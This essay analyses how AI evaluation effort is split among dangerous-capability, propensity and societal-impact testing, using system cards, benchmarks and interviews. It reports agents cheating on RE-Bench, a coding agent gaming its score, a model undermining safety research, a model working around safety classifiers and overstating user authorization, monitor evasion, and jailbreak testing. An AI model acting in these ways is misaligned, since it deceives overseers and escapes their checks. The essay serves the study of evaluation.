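# Dividing AI Evaluation Effort among Dangerous Capabilities, Behavioral Tendencies and Societal Impacts

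## What are the three things that can be measured, and why choose among them?

AI evaluation measures AI systems and the consequences of using them. Companies that develop large models evaluate them before and after release, as do government institutes, university groups and independent testing organizations. The results can influence whether a company releases a model, what safeguards it adds and what rules governments write. Most of the work addresses one of three questions: what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, and what happens to people and institutions once it is in use. A team that spends a month on one of these has a month less for the others. Dividing the effort sensibly depends on knowing what each kind of evaluation measures.

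*Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes a model that can write malicious code when told to but doesn't do so unprompted. Testing only the model's coding skill or only its unprompted behavior would miss the other. Neither test would show whether anyone actually uses the model's code to do damage, which is a third thing to measure.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when testers prompt, equip or train it to do its best. For the model in the example, testers would ask directly for malware, supply programming tools and a practice network, perhaps train away the model's refusals, and then record whether the code works. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. An ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, is a *dangerous capability*.

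A *propensity* is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way in a given range of situations. A *propensity evaluation* measures how often, and under what conditions, a model shows a behavior it could avoid. Here the testers would give the model thousands of ordinary programming jobs and count the hidden flaws nobody asked for. They might also request malware and count the refusals. Many authors call this an "alignment evaluation" or "behavior evaluation."

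*Field-impact measurement* covers what happens to people, organizations or populations when AI is in use. Investigators would look for computers infected with code that the model had written, count the victims, add up the cost of repairs, and try to estimate how much of the damage attackers would have done without the model.

In practice, capability evaluations differ from propensity evaluations most visibly in how hard testers push the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, and must match them to what potential misusers could manage. CeSIA describes the aim of such testing as an upper bound on risk, but *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can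 and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the fundamental limitations of current evaluations. If testers fail to get malware from a model, they learn only that their own methods did not produce it.

### From ability to harm

A system's capabilities and tendencies do no damage by themselves. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, describes a causal chain that runs from capabilities and tendencies, through the system's "affordances", to its behavior and then to its effects on the world. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing its surroundings. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds that they determine which capabilities the system has a chance to express. For example, a model that can write a computer worm cannot release it without a network connection.

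| Link in the chain | In the malicious-code example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The model produces working malware when testers push it | Capability evaluation |
| Tendency | The model inserts malicious code unasked, or complies when a user asks for it | Propensity evaluation |
| Opportunity | The model has network access, or a criminal has an account, and filters and reviewers let the code through | Tests of safeguards and records of use |
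| Harm | The code runs on somebody's machine and does damage | Field-impact measurement |

A model can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person intends the harm, and the model needs only the ability and a readiness to comply. In misalignment, the model does something harmful that nobody asked for, such as writing malicious code. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, offer a rule of thumb for both cases: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

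The links roughly multiply rather than add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers give the model ten million jobs a month, that it plants a malicious flaw in one job per million, that half of these flaws work, and that human reviewers miss one working flaw in five. The expected result is 10 planted flaws × 0.5 × 0.2, or one live flaw a month. Halving any factor halves the result, and reducing any factor to zero makes the result zero. A capability evaluation helps estimate what share of the flaws work, and a propensity evaluation helps estimate how often the model plants them, though a test of ten thousand jobs would almost certainly find none. Only measurement in the field covers the live flaws and the damage they do. The factors are not independent, because a more capable model would probably also hide its flaws better, so reviewers would miss more of them.

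This structure explains why people can argue for a model's safety from different links. If the model is too weak to write working malware, its tendency to do so hardly matters yet. If developers had very good evidence that it never attempts harm, they could tolerate more ability, at least as far as misalignment goes. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) sketches a deliberately simplified procedure along these lines. Developers first ask whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it were trying to, and they evaluate its tendencies only when they can no longer rule this out.

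Field evidence starts with the harm, and investigators reason back along the chain to its causes. One confirmed infection proves that every link held at least once, which no laboratory test can do. But it comes after the damage, and it may not show which link would be easiest to break. A year without infections is even harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, it may reliably refuse, or no competent criminal may have tried it yet, and each would call for different precautions. Toxicologists face a related problem, because a substance's hazard and people's exposure to it are separate quantities.

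### Where the terms come from

The distinction between ability and tendency predates the terms now used for it. *Thinking about What Are Propensity Evaluations?*, a draft on the terminology, dates "alignment evaluation" to a paper of December 2021. The two kinds of evaluation became prominent as a pair in May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centers proposed "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations" to find models that posed extreme risks. They illustrated such risks with tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their nine dangerous capabilities include cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to escape its environment and keep copies of itself running. The alignment evaluations would look for behavior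 such as resistance to being shut down, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems.

Two months later, Hubinger sharpened the contrast by saying that a capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, while an alignment evaluation tests under what circumstances it would actually try. The wording is useful because it makes ability conditional on trying. A model that never writes malware in ordinary use might still be able to, so evaluators have to get it to try, by instruction or by training.

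The term "propensity evaluation" followed in October 2023, in online debates about responsible scaling policies, which are companies' commitments to tie further development to safety measures. One participant objected to reserving the name "safety evaluations" for tests of what a model would try to do, because tests of ability can support a case for safety just as well. The participant proposed calling the tests of what a model would try to do "propensity evaluations" instead. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024), the published version of the draft, traces the term's first appearances from that month to January 2024. The draft defines propensities as relative priorities between different kinds of behavior, and the definition covers only what a model does, not why. This narrow scope is the term's main advantage. The word "alignment" suggests a verdict on whether the model pursues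 what people intend, and a count of hidden flaws in code, which describes only behavior, does not justify that verdict by itself.

Neither half of this pairing extends to society at large. Shevlane and colleagues left out what they called structural risks, those that depend especially heavily on social, political and economic forces, on the ground that testing a model sheds less light on them. Another group, mostly at the same company and with some of the same people in it, made those outside forces its starting point. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, borrowed from safety engineering the idea that accidents in complex systems come from interactions, so that checking each component in isolation does not suffice. They proposed three layers of evaluation, each taking in more context:

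- *Capability* concerns the AI system and its technical parts. For misinformation, the question at this layer is how likely the system is to produce false statements.
- *Human interaction* concerns the people who use the system or see its output. Whether anyone believes the false statements may depend on who is reading and on whether the product labels synthetic content.
- *Systemic impact* concerns society, the economy and the natural environment. Damage to public knowledge depends further on such things as the presence of institutions that check facts.

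These layers do not match the division into capability, propensity and field impact, and this is a persistent source of confusion. Weidinger and colleagues' capability layer includes stereotyped images and factual errors, many of which reflect tendencies. Their human-interaction layer includes both controlled psychology experiments and studies of hospitals and police units that already use a system, but only the latter are field measurements. When a writer who uses these layers reports that most evaluations concern capabilities, that does not mean most of them test for dangerous capabilities.

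Later taxonomies have kept the original pair and added to it. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups the literature into capabilities, propensities and control. Control evaluations test whether safety measures still work when the AI tries to get around them. In the chain above, these tests mostly concern opportunity. The European code uses the same vocabulary. According to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires providers looking for sources of risk to examine a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities.

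### Cases on the border

It works better to classify a study by the quantity the researchers report than by its method, because the same prompts can serve different purposes. Most studies that are hard to classify can then be split into parts that are each clear.

CeSIA defines sycophancy as a propensity to tell users what the model thinks they want to hear instead of what it internally takes to be true. If a user proposes a wrong answer to a physics problem and the model agrees, it may have deferred to the user, or it may not have known the answer. CeSIA makes the same point about truthfulness, which combines knowing the facts with reporting them honestly. A model's truthfulness score can rise because it has learned more physics, even if it has become no more honest. An evaluation of sycophancy therefore needs a capability baseline, a separate measurement of whether the model could have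 answered correctly. Determining whether sycophancy leads users to make worse decisions requires field-impact measurement.

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Hubinger counts a test of how easily a model can be jailbroken as an alignment evaluation, and Shevlane and colleagues list resistance to malicious users among the behaviors that alignment evaluations should examine. Weidinger and colleagues treat adversarial testing as a method for evaluating capabilities that can double as a measure of human interaction, because the tester's experience shows how much friction a malicious user would meet. These views conflict less than they appear to, because jailbreak tests can measure more than one thing. The share of attempts that succeed measures a tendency under pressure, while the quality of any malware the model then produces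 measures an ability that its refusals had concealed. A filter outside the model that stops the output limits the opportunity for misuse. Once a reliable jailbreak is public, a high refusal rate on plain requests gives little assurance against misuse.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluation, includes "human uplift" studies among capability evaluations because they measure a model's ability to help people with harmful tasks. In such a study, researchers might give one group of novices an AI model and another group only ordinary internet access, set both a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and compare the results. These trials superficially resemble studies of social impact, but the paper's classification seems right, because the researchers recruit the participants and assign the task. The result therefore does not show how many people outside the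 laboratory would attempt such a task. But the trial needs volunteers, supervision and time, so its budget may be much closer to a field study's than to an automated test's.

For bias, the line to draw is between a model's propensity and its societal impact. The European code lists discriminatory bias among a model's propensities, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* places bias and stereotypes among the things that evaluators can examine in a base system, before it has any particular application. A researcher can measure this propensity by submitting pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and averaging the difference in the model's ratings. Discrimination in hiring also depends on what employers do with the ratings, so measuring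 it requires studying the hiring itself. A recruiter may overrule the ratings, or a firm may interview only the ten highest-rated applicants out of a thousand, in which case a small difference in ratings can become a large difference in who gets an interview.

Some test runs bear on both ability and tendency. CeSIA mentions a run on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills from the evaluation organization METR, in which an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task properly. The run was meant to measure ability, but the cheating gave evidence of a tendency and left the agent's ability unknown.

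### What effort consists of

Evaluation effort draws on several resources that cannot be freely exchanged for one another. Staff design the tests, run them and read the transcripts. Computing power is needed to run the model, including repeated attempts, long reasoning and any further training for elicitation. Experts such as virologists and security specialists write tasks and judge answers. Shevlane and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of many evaluations, but think some capabilities and behaviors will still need human raters or conversation partners. People outside the developer have little access to unreleased models. Shevlane and colleagues consider internal evaluation irreplaceable because a company's own researchers know the model's design and can work with it more deeply than outside access allows. Time before release is also limited, and they suggest that standards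 or regulation could set a minimum.

How much the three kinds of measurement compete depends on which resource is short. Capability and propensity evaluations of a new model share the time before release, and often the same staff. A study of what happened to a model's users cannot begin until the model has users, so it doesn't use that time, but it does compete for money and people. An extra million dollars would buy more computing immediately, but it would buy a second week with an unreleased model only if the developer agreed to delay the release.

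This is also why statements about the "share" of effort need a unit. Consider an invented developer that runs 50 evaluations in a year for $1 million and describes them in a report of 20 pages:

| | Capability | Propensity | Field impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (of 50) | 39 (78%) | 10 (20%) | 1 (2%) |
| Money (of $1 million) | $300,000 (30%) | $200,000 (20%) | $500,000 (50%) |
| Pages (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 9 (45%) | 1 (5%) |

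Counting tests, money and pages gives three different but accurate descriptions of the developer's priorities. Very few of its tests measure its effect on society, yet it spends the most money on studying that effect. Tendencies received the least money but fill almost as many pages as abilities. Page count is a rough measure of attention, meaning what executives, regulators and journalists read and discuss.

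The best-known figures on how evaluation effort is divided are counts of tests. Google DeepMind (2023), summarizing the survey by Weidinger and colleagues, put 85.6 percent of the evaluations at the capability layer, 9.1 percent at human interaction and 5.3 percent at systemic impact. The survey counts each set of prompts with a scoring method as one evaluation, and each study with human participants as one, regardless of cost. The percentages show that published tests of systemic impact were rare in October 2023, but they do not measure the money or expert time spent on those tests. They also do not give the share devoted to dangerous capabilities, because the capability layer includes many tests of tendencies.

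## How is evaluation effort divided today, and what tilts it toward capabilities?

Writers on AI evaluation often claim that capability testing takes most of the effort. The 2023 survey of published tests fits this claim, but it counts all tests equally regardless of size and is now three years old. Newer sources make it possible to count benchmark questions, pages of company reports, and how much detail developers give about social impact. By some of these measures, behavioral tendencies get more attention than capabilities. All of them show very little measurement of what happens to people once a model is in use.

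### Benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six popular benchmarks, containing 194,955 questions in total, against the European Union's Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities for developers of the most powerful models to examine. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was used to classify which of these 22 items each question tested. Experts labeled 597 of the questions by hand to check the classifications. Agreement between the model and the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 would be perfect.

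| Item in the code | Kind | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing images, sound and other media | Capability | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Capability | 31 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Capability | 17 |
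| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | Propensity | 15 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| Automated AI research | Capability | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 |

Taken at face value, the count contradicts the common claim that evaluation favors capabilities. More than 94 percent of the labels were for propensities, and hallucination alone accounted for 61.6 percent of the relevant questions in the average benchmark. Prandi and colleagues suggest this is because researchers worried about visible failures such as bias and misinformation long before models could act with much autonomy.

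The result depends heavily on the labels, however. The team counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, and 88,648 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Like truthfulness scores, this mixes ignorance with a behavioral tendency, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If MMLU's hallucination questions are counted as tests of ability instead, the share of labels on propensities falls from 94 to 53 percent. The team also labeled 27,816 MMLU questions as tests of reliability, reasoning that a model's scores vary between academic subjects. Counting those as tests of ability too lowers the share to 40 percent, and about 70 percent of the remaining propensity labels come from a single social bias benchmark, BBQ.

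The choice of benchmarks also favored tendencies, because the team left out coding and mathematics tests, which it considered largely irrelevant to safety. It had first listed 23 benchmarks that appear in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. Twenty of these test general abilities such as programming, reading and arithmetic, two test tendencies, and one concerns biosecurity. All five companies reported MMLU scores, but only two reported BBQ. Readers could therefore cite the paper to show either that nearly all questions concern tendencies or that nearly all benchmarks concern abilities.

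The lowest counts in the table stay the same however the categories are labeled. Of almost 195,000 questions, only 48 cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction combined. Even fewer cover behavior that could lead to a loss of human control, whether the ability to evade oversight or the tendency to seek power. The code's item on misalignment with human intent has 813 questions, but most come from philosophy exams and ask about ethical theories. These popular benchmarks therefore contain many questions about everyday failures but few about severe risks, for both capabilities and propensities.

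That finding covers only six benchmarks. Companies use more specialized tests for severe risks, some of them confidential, and commission outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues mention this work but left it out because they wanted to assess what companies commonly offer as public evidence. Some of this work does appear in the reports that companies publish with new models.

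### Pages in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) yields a rough count for the 192 pages between the introduction and the appendix:

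| Subject | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (biology and chemistry, autonomy, cyberattacks) | 32 | 17% |
| Ability to evade safeguards and monitoring | 8 | 4% |
| Other abilities (coding, science, office work and so on) | 40 | 21% |
| Alignment assessment, without the pages on evasion | 41 | 21% |
| Responses to harmful requests, bias, misuse of agents, hostile instructions in documents | 31 | 16% |
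| Safeguards against cyber misuse | 7 | 4% |
| Model welfare | 27 | 14% |
| Summaries and introductions | 6 | 3% |

Abilities take up about 80 pages and tendencies about 72. The difference means little, because sections often begin mid-page and a few pages on agents could go in either group. Among the severe risks alone, the division is almost even, with 40 pages on dangerous abilities and evasion and 41 on alignment. Counting tests instead of pages would give a very different division, because the chapter on other abilities covers more than thirty named tests at roughly a page each, whereas eighteen pages of the alignment chapter cover a single automated audit of the model's behavior.

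No section covers the model's effects on users or society, though two passages come close. One reports on monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic, which measures tendencies under real conditions. The other tries to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is an effect on an institution, but only the one that built the model.

Two days later OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which opens with the seven facts about the launch's safety that the company considers most important. The first concerns a dangerous capability. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber capability that the company calls Critical. Four others concern the model's behavior, such as whether it resists jailbreaks and stays within what a user has authorized. The remaining two concern monitoring, including the result that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors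 when testers push it to. None of the seven concerns effects on users or society.

Anthropic's next card, from November 2026, seems to follow the same plan as its September one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through it chapter by chapter, and the chapters are in the same order, with severe risks first, then cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, and agents.

Page counts don't measure emphasis, because a company can discuss an unwelcome result at length and still play it down. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with cards from OpenAI and Google and with older ones from Anthropic. In its main example, tests by a British government institute found Claude Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system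 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported this and other setbacks but gave them little prominence under a reassuring headline. The analysts found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A long chapter can also omit the figure a reader most needs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the November card gives a rate for evaluation awareness but hardly any estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behavior.

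### What developers report about social impact

The largest study of reporting on social impact appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties, meaning people other than the model's developer. They looked for seven topics:

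- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content

Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 means no evaluation, and a 1 means only a vague mention, such as a remark that the model can be biased. A 2 means a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 means enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

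Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. In reports published at release, companies averaged 0.56, academic developers 0.77 and government developers 0.36. Averages differed widely between companies, with Google at 1.30, OpenAI at 0.74, Anthropic at 0.51 and the French company Mistral at 0.32. Only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of labelers and moderators.

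The gap between 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties probably exaggerates the difference in their diligence. The team included developers' reports whether or not they dealt with social impact, so a report could easily score 0. It included third-party papers only if they had passed peer review and a search for one of the seven topics had found them. The scores also reflect how fully a source describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. The developers' score is informative even without the comparison, because it is lower than the score for a vague mention.

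Reporting on bias and the environment has declined, though not smoothly. These are average scores for selected quarters:

| Quarter of release | Models | Bias | Environment | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

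The early quarters contain few models, and part of the fall could come from new developers who report little, so comparisons within one company are more convincing. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar trends at Google and Anthropic. Bias scores recovered in the last quarter they studied, but environmental scores did not. Anthropic's September 2026 card has seven pages on political bias, social bias and elections, and no section on energy or emissions.

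Despite its title, the study covers only properties of models and of their production. It includes bias and hate speech in a model's output, which are propensities, and the emissions, financial costs and moderators' working conditions involved in building and running the model. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model. Their figures therefore can't show how much field-impact measurement takes place. This is an inference, but developers who disclose so little about matters under their own control probably disclose even less about more distant consequences.

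These counts don't measure money or working hours, and developers publish very little about how they divide either. OpenAI mentions that monitoring Astra for misbehavior has a "significant compute cost" but gives no amount. The only evidence on staffing is an anecdote from an interviewee at a non-profit developer, who told Reuel and colleagues that the developer lacked research personnel for social impact evaluations. The common claim is therefore well supported when effort is measured by the number of tests and benchmarks, doubtful when measured by pages, and untested when measured by money.

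### Incentives that favor capability testing

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. The sample is too small to represent the industry, and few of the people the team approached outside Europe and North America replied, but the interviews are still the most direct evidence about developers' motives. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often take place only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

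Capability scores help sell products. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT-6 Astra* advertises 98 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers performance and scientific work before safety and alignment. Anthropic also reports ExploitBench among the cyber capability tests in its September system card. A score that interests buyers can also inform a decision about risk, so a developer gets some of its dangerous-capability testing as a by-product of marketing. The overlap is much smaller for biological weapons, because companies don't want to attract the customers who would value a high score.

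Safety frameworks create a separate demand for capability testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) aims to identify the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and to detect when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development. To apply such rules, a company has to test capabilities but does not have to measure how often the model deceives people. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is one partial exception, because it connects its risk scenarios, which fall under malicious use and loss of control, to particular model behaviors.

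The thresholds also help motivate researchers outside the companies to build capability tests, though nobody has measured how common this is. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, Maksym Andriushchenko presented PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out the later stages of training another model by themselves. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the safety organization FAR.AI, he justified the project by pointing out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all name autonomous AI research in their frameworks.

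The law focuses less exclusively on capabilities than the companies' frameworks do. Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties usually depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, which serves as a proxy for its capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, also uses legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute said in Seoul that lawmakers use compute thresholds because they are easy to measure, although they track risk poorly. But once a model falls under the European rules, its developer must examine propensities as well as capabilities, monitor the model after release, and report serious incidents. If regulation is one of the few things that make companies run an evaluation, as the interviewee said, these duties encourage the neglected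 kinds of evaluation.

Governments have also shown more interest in national security than in social impact, though there is little evidence that this changes companies' priorities. Reuel and colleagues examined reports that developers had produced with the British government's institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered subjects such as biosecurity. Simula recounts that in 2026 the US government issued an emergency export-control directive citing national security, and that Anthropic responded by shutting down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user. A company that has gone through this has good reason to find out how its models could be misused. Political pressure may also discourage attention to social impact. One interviewee said of bias that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay."

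However, an interest in security can also lead to evaluations of tendencies. The British institute measured a tendency when it tested whether Mythos 5 would undermine safety research. In a six-month joint study of data leaks by AI agents, South Korea and Singapore found that an agent can leak sensitive information while completing its task flawlessly. In a policy statement of September 2026, OpenAI asked for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to preserving human control.

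Another explanation is that capabilities are easier to score than behavioral tendencies. A computer can check overnight whether thousands of programs pass their tests. At the Seoul workshop, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI complained that there are benchmarks for how well a model codes but none for how often it will delete a company's live database. He added that serious failures are rare by definition, so even a year of testing may reveal little. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT described asking a coding agent to improve the prompt for a toy planning problem. The agent got a perfect score by writing the answer into the prompt, and someone had to inspect its work to see that the result was worthless.

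The interviews partly support this explanation. One interviewee said that sensitive content gets more attention than other social impacts because it is easier to define and measure, and another described designing new methods as "incredibly time consuming." But difficulty cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting, because developers knew how to estimate emissions in 2022 and many published their estimates. Reuel and colleagues therefore distinguish topics that lack good methods, such as privacy and moderators' working conditions, from topics that companies have chosen to neglect.

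Capability tests are also losing their scoring advantage for the most capable models. Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, said in Seoul that the latest models match or beat the experts who write and grade many biology benchmarks. Questions at the frontier of a field have no agreed answer, so her group has started to test predictions against unpublished experimental results. Andriushchenko's test needs an automated judge to catch agents that download somebody else's model and present it as their own. Good capability tests of this kind take far more thought than an exam with an answer key.

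The last common explanation is that findings about social impact can embarrass a company. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Yet fear of embarrassment can also lead to more testing. Developers reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other topic, and two interviewees linked this to reputation. One of them noted that corporate risk management already covers toxic output, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. Companies plausibly measure failures that any user can provoke and post online, and keep quiet about figures that only they have. If so, fear for reputation mainly affects what companies publish about the environment, not what they measure, and companies with low reporting scores may still do a good deal of internal measurement, though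 the interviews don't establish how much.

### Commercial reasons to measure misbehavior

Most of these incentives developed when models mainly answered questions. If a chatbot has a bad tendency, the user can ignore the bad answers it produces, but an agent with access to files, payments and company systems can do damage before anyone reads its output, so its tendencies matter directly to the customer. Gleave called unreliability one of the main obstacles to real-world use of AI, and Kim said that evaluation is shifting from what a model knows to what an agent does.

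OpenAI's announcement presents Astra as the world's most intelligent model and also as its most aligned one, which makes alignment a selling point. The company tests whether the model makes unauthorized transactions or loses data in realistic workplace settings, and it compared Astra with its predecessor on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, it also monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. OpenAI uses its own computing budget for this work, so it evidently expects some benefit, whether from customers, from regulators or from avoiding accidents.

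Accidents have probably done as much as customers to bring about this change in priorities. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models got into real organizations' systems during evaluations. In August 2026 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was keeping advanced training paused while it established alignment benchmarks, and that customers would have to wait longer for new agents. Delays can put a company behind its competitors, so OpenAI's willingness to accept them is better evidence of changed priorities than any page count.

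The commercial motive to look for misbehavior is strongest when the misbehavior hurts the customer, such as by deleting a database or falsely claiming to have finished a job. It is weaker when misbehavior helps finish the customer's task, because the customer may never complain. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 found that in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Sales pressure also gives a developer little reason to find out what happens to people outside the transaction, such as job applicants ranked by a customer's agent, because they have no contract with the developer and no purchase to withhold.

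## What can a dangerous-capability test establish?

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is good evidence that the model has that capability. A low score is much harder to interpret, yet developers have often used low scores to argue that a model is safe.

### From threat to score

A test begins with a threat model, which describes how somebody could use the AI to cause a particular harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno recommends specifying who the actor is, what they already have, which obstacle the AI removes and which obstacles remain. An explanation of uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person no closer to a bomb, because that person has no centrifuges, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry could gain more from it.

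Testers then design a safe stand-in for the harmful task. Britain's AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. The institute's earlier tests had covered single hacking skills, whereas a real attacker must chain dozens of steps across many machines. The choice of stand-in limits what testers can conclude from the score. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology, where spotting errors that researchers have planted in a published protocol is a different skill from helping somebody work out why an experiment failed.

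Test results also depend on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that testers choose. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats these conditions as part of the system under test, so a score applies to a model with particular tools and a particular budget. One version of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. Success was still rising at that limit, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, so an attacker with more money might do better.

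Better tools can improve a model's test results more than a bigger budget can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one class of software flaw in a benchmark. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding program that supplies tools and feeds back results. The model then exploited 71 percent of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

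In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked each agent to choose the next step. The best two met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints then showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to use. An expert could supply such a hint and a novice probably could not, so the low score is more reassuring about use by novices than about use by experts.

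Finally, testers compare the score with human performance. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the risk depends on how much further an attacker gets with the model than with a search engine, and an exam cannot measure that.

### Why success proves more than failure

If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, its success sets a lower bound on its ability, because later tests may reveal more ability but cannot overturn this result. The bound applies to tasks like the one in the test. The model might do worse against a company with alert defenders, or better where it is free to try methods that the test ruled out.

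A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the test was likely to expose that ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a model can write working malware. If their methods would reveal the ability 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 percent. If their methods would reveal it only 30 percent of the time, the same failure leaves the probability at about 15 percent. However, nobody knows the detection rate. GPT-4 Turbo's first testers could not have known that better scaffolding would raise its score from 5 to 71 percent.

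### The argument from inability

Low scores support a simple argument for safety: the model cannot cause the harm, so its tendencies do not matter. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. **Coverage:** The testers have identified every route by which the model could cause the harm.
2. **Valid stand-ins:** A model that could follow one of these routes could also do the corresponding test task.
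3. **Full elicitation:** If the model could do the test task, the testers would have gotten it to.
4. **Failure:** The testers did not get it to.
5. **Stability:** The model will not gain the missing ability before the next test.

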